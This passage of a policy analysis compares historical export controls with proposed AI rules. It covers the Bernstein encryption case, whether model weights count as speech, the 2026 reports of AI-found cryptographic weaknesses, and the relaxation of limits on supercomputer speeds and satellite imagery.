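The NSA may also have become less opposed to strong encryption because it had other ways to read messages. In 2013, newspapers citing leaked documents reported that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards and products after losing this dispute. It is unclear how much officials were counting on such methods in 1999.

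Lobbying best explains when the government relaxed its export controls. The lobbying was persuasive because strong encryption was available abroad, and companies could point to foreign competitors that gained from the limits. American software was as far ahead as ever, but the best American ciphers were no longer much stronger than those foreigners could get elsewhere, so the limits had a high commercial cost and protected little.

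### Bernstein v. United States

The appeals court ruling came in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995.

US export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let the programmer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption code, but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP took advantage of this in 1997 by shipping its source code to Europe in printed books and scanning the pages.

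Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, because people needed official permission before they could speak. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline for a final decision. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

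The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they could. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The case is famous but set no binding precedent.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit similarly held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code. The next year, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, the Second Circuit also accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that regulations of what a program does have to meet a less demanding test than restrictions on ideas. Publishing source code is therefore probably protected speech in the United States, but the protection is limited.

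### Whether weights are speech

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The question would arise only if the government began to license open release, because American export rules already exempt published weights.

The case for protecting model weights as speech starts from *Bernstein v. United States*. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and improve their work, and a rule requiring them to get the government's permission first would be a prior restraint. A developer might add that a government able to license weights could favour models whose answers it liked.

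One counterargument is that people don't write or read weights. A cryptographer could read Snuffle and learn how it worked, but a person can learn almost nothing from the trillion numbers a training run produces without running them on a computer. The Ninth Circuit majority stressed that people can read source code and left open whether the First Amendment protects compiled programs, which normally only machines read. Weights seem more like compiled programs. They also differ from digital music files, which contain a musician's performance and so hold something the First Amendment protects, even though people can't read the files without a machine. Someone who downloads weights mostly wants a tool that will write, program or hack for them.

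This objection is strong enough that weights would probably receive less protection than source code. The government would also have a better case for restricting a model's weights than for restricting the research paper published with them. But even under the weaker test in Corley, it would have to show that the restriction served an important purpose and was not much broader than necessary. Evidence that a model can break into real networks would help the government show this, though a general wish to stay ahead of China might not.

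Vagle's advice makes sense because a licensing law with safeguards might survive whichever way the courts decide. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban and prove that the ban was justified. Anthropic's proposed bill, under which Commerce would need a judge's order to block a model, is closer to this standard than the June 2026 letter was. Bernstein would have been a less direct precedent for challenging that letter, because it restricted the use of a service rather than the publication of weights.

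### The AI companies' discoveries of 2026

A large enough quantum computer, if one is built, could break RSA and similar methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards, which an unreleased Claude model had found. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* quotes cryptographers who considered the attack far from practical. One of them, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves.

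Two days later the NSA disclosed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries, which affected encryption already in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that a US official had confirmed these differed from Anthropic's published work. The NSA called the danger a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The White House repeated the joint statement's wording on 3 December, CNA reported.

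The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still expose those messages in the future. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement on 5 December, after a week in which cryptocurrency prices had plunged. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards were unaffected. Neither the companies nor the government named the weak systems. These are probably public-key methods such as RSA or its common alternative, elliptic-curve encryption, since the post-quantum standards replace those methods.

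The companies restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", but did not mention an order or request. The government does not seem to have claimed responsibility for the decision to withhold details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and wrote that he could not "give you all the details yet", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. He did not say who had set this limit.

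Officials could still press the companies for discretion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying it was "critical" that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord. The companies also had their own reasons to be careful, since publishing a working attack could have harmed their customers and exposed their systems. The public evidence fits a joint decision better than a government order.

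GCHQ had hidden the existence of its discovery. In 2026 officials revealed that weaknesses existed, hid how to exploit them and urged everyone to upgrade. Foreign researchers now know there is something to find, much as Flyorov learned from the missing papers on fission. The disclosure also made the weaknesses less useful to the NSA for spying, although the agency might still use them on messages it has already collected or on targets that upgrade slowly. Officials apparently thought that others might soon make the same discoveries. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside America are doing such research too.

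Upgrades take long enough to make this a serious problem. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, but the federal deadline is 2030, and Britain's target is the start of 2031. Secrecy would have to last about four years to protect everyone until then, slightly longer than Cocks's lead over the inventors of RSA. If foreign AI developers trail American ones by less than a year, they could find the same weaknesses while most organisations are still upgrading.

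## Supercomputers and satellite images: limits tied to foreign supply

Between 1994 and 2002, the US government raised the speed threshold for computer export licences seven times because ordinary machines kept passing it. It also loosened its limits on satellite images as foreign companies improved, and since 2020 it has compared each new American satellite system with its competitors. Of the three older cases, this satellite rule comes closest to tying a control to a lead over other countries.

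### Supercomputer thresholds

Fast computers can help a country design nuclear weapons and break codes. American export rules therefore required a licence for machines above a set speed. Until 2006, the rules stated this speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated this figure from a machine's design and did not have to measure it.

The first two rows below give the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer. The other rows give the limits for countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers faced a stricter limit until August 2000. Some dates are when the president announced a change, and others are when it took effect.

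| Date | Limit for military buyers | Limit for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
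| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Microprocessors were getting faster, and manufacturers were putting more of them in each machine. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer because the export rules treated it as one.

The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by saying it expected machines with 32 Intel Itanium processors to be widely available within months, according to IT World Canada. If such a machine reached 190,000 MTOPS, each processor contributed about 5,900, nearly four times the 1994 limit for a whole supercomputer.

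The unit introduced in 2006, the weighted teraflop, measured trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type. An ordinary processor counted at 0.3 of its peak speed, and a vector processor, common in specialised supercomputers, at 0.9. An ordinary processor that did four operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles a second would count as 0.0036 weighted teraflops, so a machine would need about 208 such processors to reach the limit.

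Congress slowed these changes after American machines reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer without licences. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* describes how exporters then had to notify the Commerce Department of planned sales to countries of concern if the machines exceeded a threshold speed. The president had to justify each new threshold to Congress, and at first had to wait 180 days before raising it. If machines doubled in speed every 15 months, they became about a third faster during the wait.

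Government auditors complained that officials were relaxing the limits without knowing what they were giving up. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 change relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its conclusion that fast computers had become uncontrollable. In testimony the same day, GAO noted that the overseas market was dominated by subsidiaries of American manufacturers. These had to obey US export rules, so Washington could still have control over a computer sold in Europe.

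In 1998, GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had not worked out how countries of concern might use these computers for defence, or at what speeds. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) added that officials had still not clearly stated which security interests they were protecting at each speed. Even in 2006, the president's justification for the new threshold did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 law, as the title of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) indicates.

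U.S. officials raised the export limits on computer speed mainly because they thought they could no longer enforce them. Danger alone cannot explain the increases, because the speed needed for a particular weapons simulation does not rise when desktop computers improve. American manufacturers still dominated the market, so the United States did not relax the limits because it had lost its lead.

### How sharp a satellite image could be

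The detail in a satellite image depends on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about two pixels when each pixel is 2 metres wide, 32 at 0.5 metres and 130 at 0.25 metres. The Commerce Department licenses private American satellites through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

Until June 2014, the American company DigitalGlobe could sell images sharper than 0.5 metres only to the US government, according to SpaceNews. It had to reduce the detail for other customers. *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* (Clark, 2014) reports that the company asked the US Department of Commerce in May 2013 to relax the limit and waited 13 months for approval. It could then immediately sell the sharpest images from its existing satellites to other customers. Via Satellite's *US Department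 of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014) adds that the company could sell images as sharp as 0.25 metres six months after its next satellite became operational.

French satellites already offered images at about 0.5 metres, so the Commerce Department's decision let an American company move ahead of its competitors. DigitalGlobe (2014) soon brought forward the launch of another satellite and cited the decision as a significant reason.

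A separate 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. An analyst told NPR that no such limit protects American territory, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023).

The limit stayed at 2 metres from 1998 until 2020, according to a NOAA briefing (Brothers, 2020), although a limit defined this way should change with the market. In October 2018, NOAA (2018) reported that finer images were not "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities" from foreign sources. In July 2020, Commerce found that foreign companies did offer them and reduced the limit to 0.4 metres (Office of Space Commerce, *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*).

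The fivefold change over those 21 months was mostly in the official judgement of what was available, rather than in the sharpness of foreign satellite images. South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A, whose processed images reach 0.4 metres, had been in orbit since 2015. *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, published by Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network that opposed the limit, had argued before the change that foreign companies already sold images at 0.4 to 0.7 metres.

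### The 2020 licensing rule

In 2019 the US Commerce Department proposed sorting all private satellite systems by the risk they posed. Companies objected that nearly every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule replaced the risk categories with three tiers based on what was already on the market. The Space Review describes the rule as a surprising turn in the industry's favour. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) says officials should ask whether a satellite's images are a market substitute for existing ones, not whether they pose the same security risk.

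The current text, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sets out the procedure:

1. The company describes its satellites. Commerce judges them by the best images they could take, even if the company plans to sell less detailed ones.
2. Within seven days of accepting the application as complete, Commerce assigns a tier. The Defense and State Departments can challenge its choice.
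3. Commerce decides on the licence within 60 days. It cannot refuse because the satellites are too capable, only because it has specific evidence that the company will break the rules.
4. If foreign competitors catch up later, Commerce moves the satellites to a lower-numbered tier with fewer conditions.

| Tier | Who already offers equivalent images | Conditions beyond the standard ones |
|---|---|---|
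| 1 | A source without an American licence, usually a foreign one | None |
| 2 | Only American licensees | The company must obey temporary orders to limit images, and needs the owner's consent to photograph another satellite in detail |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus possible custom limits for one year, which officials can extend to three |

Custom limits can last longer than three years only if the secretary of defense or state personally asks. The limit on images of Israel applies in every tier.

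Suppose an American company is the first to offer shortwave infrared images, which can help tell minerals apart, at a resolution of 10 metres. Its satellites go into Tier 3 because nobody else has such images, and the Defense Department obtains a one-year ban on selling the images. During that year, a second American company with the same capability applies. It also goes into Tier 3, because customers still cannot buy such images from anyone.

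When the ban ends, both companies move to Tier 2. The government can still order them to stop photographing a war zone, and the order would work because no one else sells equivalent images. Once a foreign company sells them, both companies move to Tier 1 and no longer have to obey such orders. If the foreign company then goes bankrupt, the two companies stay in Tier 1.

NOAA itself used the last two steps to illustrate the rule. In practice, the American companies might have waited years to reach Tier 1. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) lists 20 metres as the sharpest resolution of foreign shortwave infrared images in mid-2023.

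The first Tier 3 limits expired on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them and kept a small number at the defense secretary's request, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. The change allowed Umbra, an American radar-satellite company, for example, to sell images at a resolution of 16 centimetres instead of 25, SpaceNews reported.

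The rule fits the claim that governments restrict what only their own country has and release what others can match. But even a satellite with no foreign equivalent normally faces custom limits for at most three years. The government assumes that foreign companies will eventually develop the same technology, and uses that time to work out how to protect itself.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

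A fixed threshold is a published number that an exporter can check a product against, but it goes out of date unless officials keep revising it. The supercomputer limits and the 2025 American threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models were both fixed. A relative threshold, such as the satellite tiers or China's proposed top-ten test, changes with the market, but someone has to decide which products are equivalent. The Israel limit shows how long that decision can take.

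NOAA publishes a list of the best foreign satellites of each type as a starting point. India's Cartosat-3 took images at a resolution of 0.25 metres, as sharp as the best American ones, but NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) did not count them as available because customers had very limited access to them. For KOMPSAT-3A, NOAA listed both the camera's original resolution of 0.54 metres and the 0.40 metres reached after processing, and a company's tier could depend on which figure officials chose.

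For radar, NOAA uses a single number, the information in each square metre of an image:

C = β × log₂(1 + SNR)

Here β is the radar's bandwidth per unit of ground area and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. NOAA treats results within 25% of each other as comparable. The best foreign system in 2023, from the Finnish company ICEYE, reached 115 bits per square metre, so an American radar would be comparable at 140 bits but not at 200. Officials also consider other factors, such as how often a satellite passes over the same place.

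The Commerce Department has an incentive to find that a foreign equivalent exists, because the rule is also meant to promote American leadership in the industry and such a finding frees an American company from restrictions. The Defense Department has the opposite incentive, and its right to challenge Commerce provides some balance.

In 2021, 61 of NOAA's 91 licences (67%) were in Tier 1. By mid-2023, 74 of 97 (76%) were. Foreign progress probably explains part of the increase, but new applicants may also have proposed less advanced satellites.

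### Whether late relaxation cost American companies their lead

When NOAA issued the 2020 rule, it argued that strict American limits had encouraged foreign competition and had arguably led some companies to set up abroad. Its best example was radar, where American companies could not sell images finer than 0.5 metres while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. NOAA argued that if limits were relaxed only after foreign companies caught up, American companies could at best match them.

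American companies appear to have kept their technical lead, according to NOAA's figures. In 2021 the best American optical images had a resolution of 0.25 metres, compared with 0.40 metres for the best foreign ones. The best American radar collected 1,619 bits per square metre, about 32 times as many as the best foreign one. These figures may overstate the commercial lead, since Umbra could not yet sell its sharpest images. NOAA dropped the American figures from its 2023 list, which makes later comparisons harder.

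The number of foreign companies grew. NOAA counted about 29 foreign systems in 2006 and estimated that more than 250 others had entered operation or planning by 2020. But many countries would have wanted their own satellites regardless of American rules. Foreign satellites are also still improving. Airbus plans to launch one in 2028 with a resolution of about 20 centimetres, according to Advanced Television's *Airbus Pléiades Neo Next satellite launching in 2028* (2026).

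American satellite companies therefore probably lost some sales, especially in radar, because the government was late to relax its limits, but they kept their overall lead. American supercomputer manufacturers likewise still dominated the overseas market in 1998, after years of limits much tighter than the later ones.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A satellite company keeps its satellites and sends customers only images, so it can stop sending new ones. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs delayed new images of the region, first by four days and then by two weeks. It said no government had required the delays, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April it began withholding images of Iran and the Gulf states indefinitely, citing a request from the US government, according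 to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

Planet called the April decision voluntary. The government may not have had the power to order it, because companies do not have to obey such orders for Tier 1 satellites. Planet restored access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In November the New York Times reported new official pressure on satellite companies, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that companies were limiting images of the Middle East.

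A closed AI model resembles a satellite in that its owner controls access to it, but publishing a model's weights is more like giving every customer a copy of the satellite. Satellite images also lose much of their military value within days, as aircraft and troops move, whereas an old model can still write code for an attack.

The one-way tier system would be safer for AI than for satellites because a published model remains available even if its developer goes bankrupt. If a foreign satellite company fails, American companies stay in Tier 1 even though the foreign equivalent has disappeared.

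The satellite timetable is too slow for AI. Secrecy can probably protect an American lead in AI for about four to eight months, so even a one-year condition would last longer than that. A 60-day review would take up a quarter to half of that time, though by 2023 NOAA was issuing satellite licences in 14 days on average.

Equivalence is also harder to judge for AI models than for satellite images, because a model can match its rivals in mathematics but trail them badly in hacking. Officials could compare each ability separately, as NOAA does with each type of sensor, so that a satellite company can sell ordinary photographs while holding back its sharpest radar images. The developer of a closed model can similarly refuse hacking requests and answer others, but publishing the weights releases all of the model's abilities together.
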